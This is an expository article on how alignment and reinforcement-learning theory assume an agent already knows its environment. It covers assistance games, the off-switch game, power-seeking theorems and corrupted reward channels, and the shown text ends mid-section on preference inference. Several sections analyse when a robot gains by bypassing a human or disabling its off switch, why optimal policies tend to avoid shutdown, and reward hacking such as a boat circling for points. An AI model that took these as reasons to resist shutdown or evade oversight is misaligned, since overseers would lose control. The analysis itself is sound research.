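# The assumption that an agent already knows its environment, in alignment and reinforcement-learning theory

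## What it means for an agent to know its environment

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn, through trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a board game or a language model that operates a computer. Its environment is everything that determines what it observes next, given its past and the action it takes. Researchers call an environment known when they assume that the agent has a correct and complete description of it before its first action. The assumption is common in the theory of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people want. Under this assumption, the agent usually has to learn only what those people want.

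The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft by Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor and a rule for where the agent starts. The transition function T gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function r(s, a) scores how much the designer wants each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

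A robot is in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a workshop where a parcel is always waiting, the right door leads to an empty storeroom, and from either room the next step brings the robot back to the hall. The reward is 1 for each step that starts in the workshop and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by γ, here 0.9, once for every step of delay. From the hall, the policy "always left" earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so its value there is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74. The policy "always right" earns no reward from the hall, so its value there is 0.

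Agarwal and colleagues prove that every process of this kind has a policy that depends only on the present state and is optimal from every starting state. An agent that knows T and r therefore can't improve its choices by using its history. An agent that doesn't know T has to rely mostly on that history.

### Planning and learning

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, separates planning from learning by whether the agent knows its environment. In planning, the agent knows the true environment and has to find the best policy. The definitions determine that policy, and the difficulty is computing it in reasonable time. In learning, the agent has to find out about the environment from what it observes while it acts. The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* draw the same contrast by counting iterations of an algorithm for a planner and data points for a learner. Bareinboim,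 Zhang and Lee (2026) write in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that standard planning methods are enough when the dynamics are known in advance, but that in many practical applications nobody fully knows them.

Exploration means taking actions that give up some immediate reward to gain information. An agent that already has T learns nothing about T by exploring, so the robot with a floor plan goes left. Without the plan, the robot has only a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible environments before it has any data. In this case, it gives probability one half to the parcels being behind the left door and one half to their being behind the right. It has to open a door to find out, and half the time it opens the wrong one and spends two steps on a trip that earns no reward.

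Regret measures this as the total reward lost over time compared with a stated reference policy, usually the best one for the true environment. After 2k steps, the robot with the floor plan has collected k parcels. The robot that guessed wrong and then corrected itself has collected k − 1, so its regret stays at 1. A robot that keeps going back through the wrong door has regret k. Leike explains that theorists call a class of environments learnable if some algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time in all of them, so that its average loss per step shrinks to zero.

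Many results about learning ignore the reward an agent loses while it learns. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) uses the other common target, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. After some number of trials, the agent must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose value is within ε of that of the best policy in a given set. Mistakes during the trials matter only because they use up trials, so the guarantee suits an agent that trains in a laboratory better than one that learns while in use.

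Suppose the storeroom door locks behind the robot. The storeroom is now a trap, meaning a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and that permanently rules out high reward. If the robot's first guess is wrong, it has lost k parcels after 2k steps, and nothing it does afterwards can reduce the loss. It cannot safely test the doors either, because entering the storeroom even once traps it. The lock makes no difference to the robot with the floor plan. Leike gives a minimal version of the case, which goes back to Marcus Hutter. One action leads to reward 1 for ever, the other leads to reward 0 for ever, and the agent does not know which is which. Whatever policy the agent adopts, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two possible environments, so the class of all environments is not learnable in the sense above.

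Theorists often rule out such cases by assuming a communicating environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The hall with unlocked doors meets this condition but not the stricter one of ergodicity, which requires that the agent eventually reach every state whatever policy it follows. An agent that always goes left never reaches the storeroom. The communicating assumption fits video games well. An Atari game restarts after each loss, as Leike points out, so the agent has little reason to be careful, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may be too damaged to learn from it.

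### How much "known" can mean

The floor plan is the clearest case, because someone has written T down and every probability in it is correct. Researchers also work with several weaker kinds of knowledge, and a result that holds for one kind may fail for another.

One is a simulator, which the literature calls a generative model. The agent can name any state and action, as often as it likes, and the simulator draws a next state from the true probabilities. The robot could query "left from the hall" once and learn the result without moving, and it could query the storeroom without getting locked in. Jamieson, in the University of Washington lecture *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, considers this the most favourable way to collect data. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, use it because it lets them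 study planning "decoupled from the complexity of exploration".

An agent needs far fewer queries to act almost optimally than to estimate all of T accurately. With |S| states and |A| actions, T has |S|²|A| entries, and the obvious method, which estimates every entry well, needs a number of queries proportional to that. Jamieson shows that about |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) queries, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to find a policy within ε of the best, and that no method can do substantially better. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the leading factor drops from ten million to ten thousand. Fewer queries are enough because the estimates of individual probabilities can be rough, as long as their errors nearly cancel when the agent averages over next states to calculate an action's value.

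When there are too many states to query one by one, though, even this simulator is a poor substitute for knowing T. Li cites a lower bound showing that, for some sets of candidate policies, the number of samples must grow with the smallest of the number of action sequences, the number of candidate policies and the number of state-action pairs. With two actions and fifty steps, there are already about 10¹⁵ action sequences. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) regard the generative model as perhaps the strongest form of access. They prove that even with it, methods that search directly among policies can still need far more samples than the environment's intrinsic difficulty of exploration would suggest.

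Weaker forms of simulator access are closer to ordinary experience. Under local access, the agent can return only to states it has already visited, which a programmer can arrange by saving the simulator's state, according to *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023). Under online access, the agent can only act or restart from the beginning. The same paper treats this as the protocol that resembles learning in the real world, but restarting gets the agent out of every trap, and an agent at work in the world usually can't restart.

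An agent can also know its environment in a different sense, by having a prior over a class that contains the true environment. Leike assumes little more than that this class is countable, such as the class of all computable environments, and that the agent gives every member a positive probability. The agent can then weight each candidate by how well it has predicted the observations so far, and choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the weighted average. Formally, this turns learning back into planning, with the agent's beliefs as part of the state. For example, the robot with its half-and-half prior can calculate the expected reward from opening a door before it moves.

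But any error in the prior carries over into the calculation. If the robot initially gives the true layout probability zero, no evidence will raise it, because Bayes' rule can only multiply that zero. And if one of the rooms may lock, a robot with a correct and well-spread prior can calculate which choice looks better, but that choice is still a gamble.

The weakest grade is a guarantee that the agent learns the environment in the limit. Leike proves a theorem of this type for Bayesian agents whose class contains the true environment. With probability one, the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the true value. The theorem doesn't cover policies the agent isn't following. Suppose the storeroom gives a little reward after all and the robot has settled on the right-hand door. It will come to predict the storeroom perfectly, but it may stay wrong about the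 left-hand door forever, since it collects no evidence there. Leike warns that this kind of convergence does not make the policy a good one. The theorem also sets no time by which the estimate must be accurate, so it allows any amount of error over any finite period. It therefore doesn't support an argument that needs the agent to know T today, or to know what would follow from an action it has never tried.

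### What the transition function leaves open

An agent can know T and still not know which state it is in. In the dark, the robot with the floor plan may be unsure which room it is standing in. The usual model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the state changes according to T but the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. The robot may have good reason to gather information, for example by feeling for a wall, but it can work out in advance what that information is worth because it knows how likely each observation is in each room. So an agent that is uncertain, and even acts to reduce its uncertainty, is not necessarily learning its environment.

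Knowing the environment is also separate from knowing the human's preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward at each step. In many alignment models, the agent never sees the reward and has to infer the reward function from human behaviour or from the answers to human queries, which are actions that ask a human about preferences, usually with a penalty. Suppose the robot has the floor plan but doesn't know whether the human wants the parcels fetched or the storeroom checked. It can find out by asking one question, without opening any doors. If it lacked the floor plan, the answer "fetch the parcels" still would not tell it which way to turn.

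In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) object that many alignment frameworks rely on the "contrived assumption" that the agent has "already perfectly identified the environment". Their main example is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows, while both have full knowledge of the environment. They argue that neither humanity nor a superintelligent agent will ever identify the environment completely, and that aligning such an agent has to include its learning things about the world that nobody knew when it started. They grant that the opposite extreme is just as unrealistic, since no one will deploy an agent that knows nothing. In their own model, the bandit alignment problem, the agent learns about the environment and the human at the same time.

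"Contrived" is a harsh word for such a common simplification. Jamieson's course also begins by assuming a known T and drops that assumption in the second lecture. Holding T fixed isolates one difficulty, and a proof that an agent goes wrong even with perfect knowledge of its environment can be more worrying because ignorance can't explain the failure. The criticism has more force against reassuring results. If a robot defers, asks or waits only because it has already computed what each of these would lead to, the reassurance depends on the robot knowing T, and one that has to learn T may behave differently. For any such result, it matters which conclusions still hold when the agent must also learn its environment, and whether they hold only where the agent can recover from its mistakes or also where there are traps.

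## How to find where an alignment result relies on a known environment

Few papers announce that the agent knows its environment. The assumption usually comes in with a symbol in a definition, or with the word "optimal" in a proof. A reader can find it in four steps:

1. List every object in the formal model: the states, the actions, T, the reward function, the priors, and any policy that the model gives to a human.
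2. Write beside each object who knows it: the agent, the human, both or neither. Where the definition gives no answer, look for the place where somebody needs the object to choose an action.
3. Replace T by a class 𝒯 of possible transition functions, and let the agent know only that the true one is in the class.
4. Go through the proof again and mark the first step that no longer follows.

An agent knows the transition probabilities T, in the sense that matters here, if its choices depend on the true T before it has seen any data. Finding T in a paper's formal model is not enough to show this, since almost every paper in the field includes it. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) has T in its formal model, but its robot starts without knowing T and learns a dynamics model from data.

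### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the assistance game that much later work builds on. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour that the robot merely watches. In the assistance game, the human and the robot both act, and their shared reward is R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions and θ is a parameter that stands for the human's preferences. The environment then moves to the next state with probability T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). The first two steps of the procedure give this list:

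| Object | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and past actions | observes them | observes them |
| Preference parameter θ | observes it at the start | has only a prior |
| Prior over starting states and θ | knows it | knows it |
| Form of the reward function R | knows it | knows it |
| Transition function T | knows it | knows it |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues specify in their definition that only the human observes the reward parameters θ, and in the accompanying text that both players know the prior. They don't state who knows the transition function T. Their assumption that both players know it becomes clear only in their computation of the best pair of policies.

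That computation is extremely hard in general, because two actors who share a goal but have different information face a decentralised POMDP, and the general algorithms for solving one take doubly exponential time. One way to simplify it is to imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players see and gives each player a rule that maps their private information to an action. A player's private information is normally a history of observations that grows at every step, but in the assistance game it is only θ, which the human learns once and which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator therefore faces an ordinary single-actor POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where Θ is the set of possible preferences. The robot can then act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ.

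If the human knows T and the robot knows only the class 𝒯, the reduction still holds, because the human's private information, now the pair (θ, T), is still fixed at the start. The number of hidden states becomes |S| × |Θ| × |𝒯|. The first claim to fail is that a belief about θ is enough. The robot needs a joint belief about preferences and environment, it learns from every transition as well as from the human's behaviour, and it may have reason to try an action just to see what happens.

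The human also has more to teach if the robot doesn't already know its environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues motivate their game with an example in which a person shows a robot where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left too long on the hotplate, and the robot asks what a button is for. These are mostly facts about the environment, which the robot already knows in the formal game, so the human can only teach it what she wants.

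Planning also takes more computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the coordinator's options as |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|, where Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the human's and robot's sets of actions. In their cooking example, the human wants one of two recipes, and each player can add one of three ingredients or nothing. That makes 4² × 4 = 64 options per step. With ten candidate transition functions that only the human can tell apart, there would be 20 combinations of recipe and transition function, and 4²⁰ × 4, or more than four trillion, options. Because the human has full information, Malik and colleagues can avoid the enumeration by calculating the value to her of each action in each hidden state and keeping only the best. The calculation uses the transition function T, and it still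 works if T is part of the hidden state, as long as the human knows T.

If neither player knows T, this shortcut fails first, because it requires the human to act on information she lacks. Her action values must then be averages over 𝒯. The coordinator's reduction can still hold, provided that the two players start with the same beliefs about T and see the same evidence. Real people and robots don't meet these conditions. For example, someone who has lived in a house for years and a robot with its own sensors each keep collecting observations that the other never sees. Their private information grows with time, and the problem is a general decentralised POMDP again.

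People can also be wrong, or still learning. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), a person's internal model of how a robot moves can be mistaken, and the robot can influence it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), people are still finding out what they like, and a robot that assumes their choices are optimal infers the wrong preferences. The next section covers how far errors about T itself distort an inferred reward function.

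### A robot that knows the preferences and still chooses wrongly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their game with an example about office supplies, which also shows what a known T contributes. In it, p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

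Suppose θ is 0.6 and the robot knows it. The robot expects 90 paperclips, worth 54, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples are worth 50 and 90 staples are worth 36, so it makes paperclips. If the machine actually yields only 80 paperclips, they are worth 48, and the robot has chosen the wrong batch despite knowing the human's preferences perfectly. It makes the same mistake for any θ between about 0.56 and 0.625, because paperclips are the best choice above 0.56 at a yield of 90, but only above 0.625 at a yield of 80. Asking the human more about what she wants won't correct this.

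A human who knows the true yield can sometimes correct for the robot's error. In the best pair of policies for the original game, she makes one of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, and the robot responds with 50 of each. Suppose that her θ is 0.6 and that she realises the robot overrates the machine. Making two paperclips would give a total of 1.2 + 48 = 49.2, while making one of each would give 1 + 50 = 51, so she makes one of each. The robot then produces the right batch, but it wrongly concludes that she is almost indifferent between paperclips and staples, which may mislead it in the next task.

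A robot that is unsure of the yield, rather than wrong about it, faces an exploration problem that does not arise in the original game. Suppose it gives probability 0.2 to a yield of 90 and 0.8 to a yield of 80. A batch of paperclips then has an expected value of 49.2, compared with 50 for a batch of 50 of each, so a robot with one batch to make should choose 50 of each. With ten batches to make, it should try paperclips first. The trial lowers the expected value of the first batch by 0.8, but there is a 0.2 chance that the yield turns out to be 90. Paperclips would then be worth 4 more in each of the nine remaining batches, so the expected gain is 7.2.

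Later work has enlarged the unknown preferences far more than the unknown environment. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the game to about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, but includes a transition distribution in the model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also includes the transition probabilities in its definition of the game, so the robot is initially uncertain only about the human's objective. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies learning and regret over many rounds, and lets the preferences change between rounds. But its game has no states, so an action in one round cannot change what is possible in the next. Its regret bound is therefore no evidence about an assistant whose actions can limit its later options, for example by locking itself in a storeroom.

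### The off-switch game

The assumption is harder to spot in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) because the game has no T. The robot has three choices. It can carry out a plan a immediately, before the human can stop it; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The plan is worth U to the human, and the robot has only a belief about U.

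"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human is rational, allowing the plan exactly when its value to her, U, is at least 0, the robot never does better by acting at once or switching itself off than by waiting for her decision. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting has an expected value of 6, because the human stops the plan when U is −10.

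To apply the procedure, first write U as a sum over outcomes x of T(x | a) × u(x), where T(x | a) is the probability that plan a leads to x and u(x) is the human's utility for x. The robot's belief is about the whole sum, so it can be unsure of T, u or both, and the same proof holds. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues even give ignorance of the environment as a reason to have the switch. A robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may still lack some fact about the world that the human has, and so choose a plan that she knows to be disastrous.

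The proof first fails in what it assumes about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states that the human knows the plan's utility, U, and the robot does not. But to know U, she has to know what the plan would lead to, as well as what she wants. If, in the example, she judges the sign of U correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 10q − 4, and the robot does better by bypassing her whenever q is below 0.6. If the plan is a change to the controls of a power station, a layperson's q may well be close to 0.5.

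Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a fallible human, but one who seldom errs when much is at stake. That assumption fits slips of attention, but someone with a false picture of the environment can be confidently wrong about the plans that matter most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' more general result, for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution, is that the robot has an incentive to wait only if, on average, the human becomes more likely to allow a plan as the plan gets better. Even a well-meaning human can fail this condition if she doesn't understand what the plans do.

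In an unknown environment, the robot can also get information from the environment itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as an important limitation that the robot's only evidence about the objective is the human's decision. If other evidence were available, they write, the robot might disable the switch, collect that evidence and then decide for itself. A robot that can try part of a plan to find out what it does has other evidence available.

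The game tree leaves another part of T implicit. The robot knows that its message will arrive, that the switch works and that waiting causes no loss. In the example, the incentive to wait disappears once the expected loss from waiting exceeds 4. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes a similar assumption about the prior, which it treats as common knowledge, but describes this as unlikely to hold in real applications.

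### Power-seeking theorems

In results that warn of danger, the assumption of a known environment is usually in the word "optimal". In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start with states, actions and T, but no reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most possible reward functions. They take any reward function, permute its values across the states in every possible way, and count how often each action is optimal.

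Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or right, where he can get either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six possible orders, death is worth 10 in two and a fruit is worth 10 in four, so going right is optimal in four cases out of six. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this argument for environments where one set of options contains a copy of another. Shutdown is typically a single state that the agent can't leave, with many alternatives elsewhere, so they conclude that policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid it. They also define the power of a state as, roughly, the best value the agent can get from it, averaged over reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, and a state that lets the agent choose between two places to stay has power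 2/3.

The counting uses T, but only the theorist has to know T, and the counting remains correct for every member of 𝒯 that has the required symmetry. However, showing that an action is optimal for most reward functions doesn't show that an agent with one of those reward functions will take it, because the agent may not know T. A Pac-Man who hasn't learned that ghosts kill may go left whatever his reward function is, and a robot that doesn't know it has an off switch has no reason to protect it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments, though they expect the key conclusions to generalise.

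Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent be optimal. They consider any procedure that turns a parameter, such as a reward function, into behaviour. They call the procedure retargetable if, whenever a parameter leads the agent to the smaller of two sets of outcomes, certain permutations of that parameter lead it to the larger set. If there are n such permutations and they never produce the same result, at least n times as many parameters favour the larger set as the smaller one. An agent that tries five buttons, estimates their rewards and then presses the best one satisfies the condition with n = 4 if the smaller set is any single button.

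A result about learning agents can still rely on knowledge of the environment, because the agent must explore well enough to acquire it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an ideal planner leaves the room for most reward functions. The learning algorithm DQN never gets out. Turner and Tadepalli point out that rewards outside the room therefore can't affect what it learns, and no permutation of the rewards will make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three further rooms, and so reach a sword as well as the key, is retargetable. The theorem therefore applies to learners only if they have discovered the options the theorist is counting. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to meet this condition more often, but they label this as speculation.

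The assumption is less visible in work on trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, suppose that training leaves an agent with a goal drawn at random from all the goals that fit its behaviour in training. The agent then meets a new state, where it can accept shutdown or carry on to other states that it never visited in training. If shutdown is optimal for one goal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could return to repeatedly gives another goal. An agent with this second goal prefers to carry on if it values the future enough, because it can collect the larger reward many times. With n such states, carrying on is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, ignoring ties, which is 90 per cent for n = 9.

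The proof compares shutdown with a policy that reaches one of those n states and keeps returning to it. The agent has never seen these states, so it can find this policy only if it already knows how they are connected. The paper ends with a list of simplifying assumptions, which includes non-negative rewards and a high discount factor but omits this knowledge. The assumption may be defensible, since an agent that has learned how doors work in one building probably knows how they work in the next. That defence depends on how well agents generalise, which the theorem does not establish.

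Even a fully repaired result would face other objections. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that showing something would help an agent reach its goals does not establish that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more closely related point that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to claims about a wide range of goals and situations.

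### Corrupted rewards, and which results carry over

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves an impossibility result that does not depend on whether the agent knows the transition function T. In its model, each state has a true reward, which the designers care about, and an observed reward, which the agent sees. A corruption function, fixed for each state, maps the true reward to the observed one. One example is a boat-racing program that scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The model leaves out agents that can influence what they learn about their reward, which is a separate problem.

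Their no-free-lunch theorem applies to an agent that can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Whatever policy the agent follows, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the agent still gets the same observations. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a true reward of g over t steps in one, it earns t − g in the other.

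Suppose a house robot sees a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and can stay in either. The signal may be accurate, or the true rewards may be the other way round. Over 100 steps, the best policy for each case earns 100. A robot that spends g steps in the shower and the rest in the kitchen earns g if the signal is accurate and 100 − g if the rewards are swapped, so in at least one case it earns at least 50 less than the best policy.

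Both members of each pair have the same T, so replacing T by a class leaves the proof unchanged, and a floor plan of the house wouldn't help the robot. A second result of Everitt and colleagues is negative even though T is known, the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there, and at most two states are corrupt. The result covers both an agent that maximises observed reward and a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward as evidence about true reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, each agent can lose 0.9 per step forever, out of a possible 1.

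This suggests that impossibility results generally carry over to larger classes of environment, but guarantees may not. If every policy does badly in some environment in a class, the same is true of any class that contains it. Three qualifications to this rule matter in practice.

The rule applies only to statements about every policy. A result about one type of agent, such as a Bayesian agent with a particular prior, has to be checked again, because the same agent with a prior over a larger class may act differently. The rule also requires the bound to stay the same as the class grows. In the no-free-lunch theorem, the bound can change because the regret of the worst policy can also grow, so that result carries over by the mirror-image proof instead.

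The power-seeking theorems are a warning rather than an impossibility result. They describe what optimal policies do, and learning agents can behave differently. DQN, for example, knows less about its environment than an ideal planner and stays in the first room for every reward function.

A guarantee can still hold when T is unknown, as the off-switch theorem does when only the robot doesn't know T. Everitt and colleagues prove another such guarantee for agents that can learn about a state's reward from a different state, for instance through stories or a supervisor's evaluations. If at most q states corrupt this information, and the agent can get information about each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, then it can learn every true reward in finite expected time, using a majority vote in the second case, and its average regret goes to zero.

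The proof, however, has the agent move at random until it has received information about each state from every relevant place. This requires a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. With one trap, this step fails, and so does the guarantee. Even without traps, the bound in the proof is finite but can be very large. For 10 states, 4 actions and an expected travel time of at most 5 steps between any two states, it is about 21 billion steps.

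### When the environment contains the agent

The third step of the procedure assumes that we can write down a class of transition functions that includes the true one. This is difficult when the environment includes other learners, because their behaviour changes as they learn, partly in response to the agent. The difficulty already arises in the assistance game. Malik and colleagues note that if we treat the human as part of the robot's environment, the dynamics depend on what the robot plans to do later, so no fixed T describes them.

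*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes Bayesian agents whose hypotheses are whole universes. Each hypothesis predicts the agent's observations and actions, as well as how everyone else behaves and learns. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even though the world keeps changing.

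It is hard to define a class of possible universes that includes the agent's own. An agent that weighs all computable universes is not itself computable, so the class of computable universes leaves out any universe that contains such an agent. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem with reflective oracles, which are mathematical constructions that give consistent answers even about programs that consult them. This shows that a suitable class exists in principle, but it doesn't provide one that a real machine could use.

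T(s′ | s, a) also treats the action a as a free input, chosen from outside the environment. But when an agent predicts its own actions, its choice gives it evidence about what others who reason the same way will do. If two identical copies play a prisoner's dilemma, each can take its own decision to cooperate as a sign that the other will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents can reach cooperation in this way. A result for agents outside their environment may therefore fail for agents that predict their own actions, even if they know everything T could express.

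### The case for holding the environment fixed

The best defence of the assumption is that it isolates uncertainty about preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used it this way in an experiment on a small grid. A simulated human steered a robot, which inferred the reward function from what it saw and then acted alone. On some runs the human went for the highest reward, and on others she chose a path that would teach the robot more, for example by visiting two good areas instead of one. The teaching paths led to lower regret across 500 random preference parameters. They measured regret against a robot that knew the true parameters, and both robots knew the grid, so all the regret came from the first robot's errors about preferences. If that robot had also been learning the grid, a poor run could have come from errors about the grid or about preferences.

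That is a good reason to fix T when comparing two ways of teaching, but it doesn't justify the same paper's remark that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the human and the machine having unequal information about the reward. That may be true on a narrow definition of misalignment, but the robot that made 80 paperclips had the right reward function and still let its owner down. Some instead defend the assumption of a known environment by arguing that capable agents will already have learned their environment, which is an empirical claim about particular systems.

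Isolation also works best when the two kinds of uncertainty don't interact, and in the paperclip example they do. If θ is 0.9, paperclips are the right choice whether the machine yields 80 or 90, so the robot doesn't need to find out which. If θ is 0.6, the right choice depends on the yield. What is worth learning about the environment therefore depends on what the human wants, and a model that fixes T from the start can't represent this.

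## How to test whether a small error about the environment matters

An agent that has to learn its environment will usually stay slightly wrong about T. Whether the error matters depends mainly on how the agent uses T. If it uses T to plan with a fixed reward function, a standard theorem limits how much reward it can lose. If it uses T to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, there may be no such limit, however small the error.

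### Planning with a slightly wrong T

Let T be the true transition function and T̂ the one the agent believes. A common measure of the error for a given state and action is the L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences between the two functions' probabilities for each next state. If the agent believes that an action leads to each of two rooms with probability 0.5, and the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, so no policy has a value above Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ).

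The simulation lemma then holds for every policy. The value that the agent calculates with T̂ differs from the true value by at most

γ × ε × Vmax / (2(1 − γ)).

The lemma appears in this form in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) includes a short proof. The value of a policy in a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The immediate reward is the same under T and T̂, so the two values differ only in the second term. Part of that difference arises because the same next state can have different values under T and T̂. This part is at most γD, where D is the largest difference in value over all states. The rest arises because T and T̂ give the next states different probabilities. An L1 distance of ε means that a probability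 of ε/2 moves from some next states to others, which changes the expected value by at most εVmax/2 before discounting. So D is at most γD + γεVmax/2, and solving for D gives the lemma.

With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the highest possible value is 10 and the error in a policy's value is at most 0.45. An agent may overrate one policy by 0.45 and underrate another by the same amount, so the policy it chooses can fall short of the best one by up to 0.9. A small error can still change the agent's choice, but only between options of nearly equal value. For example, the robot that overrated its paperclip machine chose the wrong batch and lost 2 out of a possible 50.

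The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that count. It enters the bound through both Vmax and the division by 1 − γ, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon. An error in the rewards is less serious. If each reward is wrong by 0.01 and T is right, the value is wrong by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), or 0.1 in the example.

The lemma can become useless for an agent that looks far ahead. At γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, it limits the error in value to 4,995, although no policy can be worth more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to how the usual proof treats errors that build up over time. They derive a bound that can't be improved and that grows sublinearly with the error in T.

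A robot that can break down shows the difference. It earns 1 on every step while it works, and it believes it will work for ever. In fact, each step carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a permanent breakdown, so ε is again 0.01. The true value is 1/(1 − 0.995γ), but the robot expects 1/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Value the robot expects | Error allowed by the lemma | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
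| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

At 0.9 the lemma is almost exact. At 0.999 it overstates the loss by a factor of six, because the robot can break down only once and the usual proof counts the same loss repeatedly. *Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* cites Lobel and Parr as evidence that the standard bound is tight, but they call the existing bounds "quite loose". Still, the exact loss at 0.999 is large, since an error of half a percentage point makes the robot lose five sixths of the value it expected.

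The lemma doesn't assume a communicating environment, so it applies even to the broken robot, which is in a trap. But it does require a small error for every state and action that the policies in question might involve. For an action the agent has never tried, the L1 distance can be as large as 2. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 90, although the maximum value is only 10. Applying the lemma therefore requires some reason to believe that ε is small, and how many samples that takes is a question about exploration.

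### Inferring preferences with a slightly wrong T

To infer a person's preferences from her behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common ones. In the first, the person acts optimally. In the Boltzmann-rational model, she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. In the maximal causal entropy model, she maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

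All three models use the transition function T to calculate the value of each action. If the learner interprets her behaviour using T₁ but she acted on T₂, the learner has the wrong behavioural model. The mathematics is the same whether the learner is wrong about the environment or she is.

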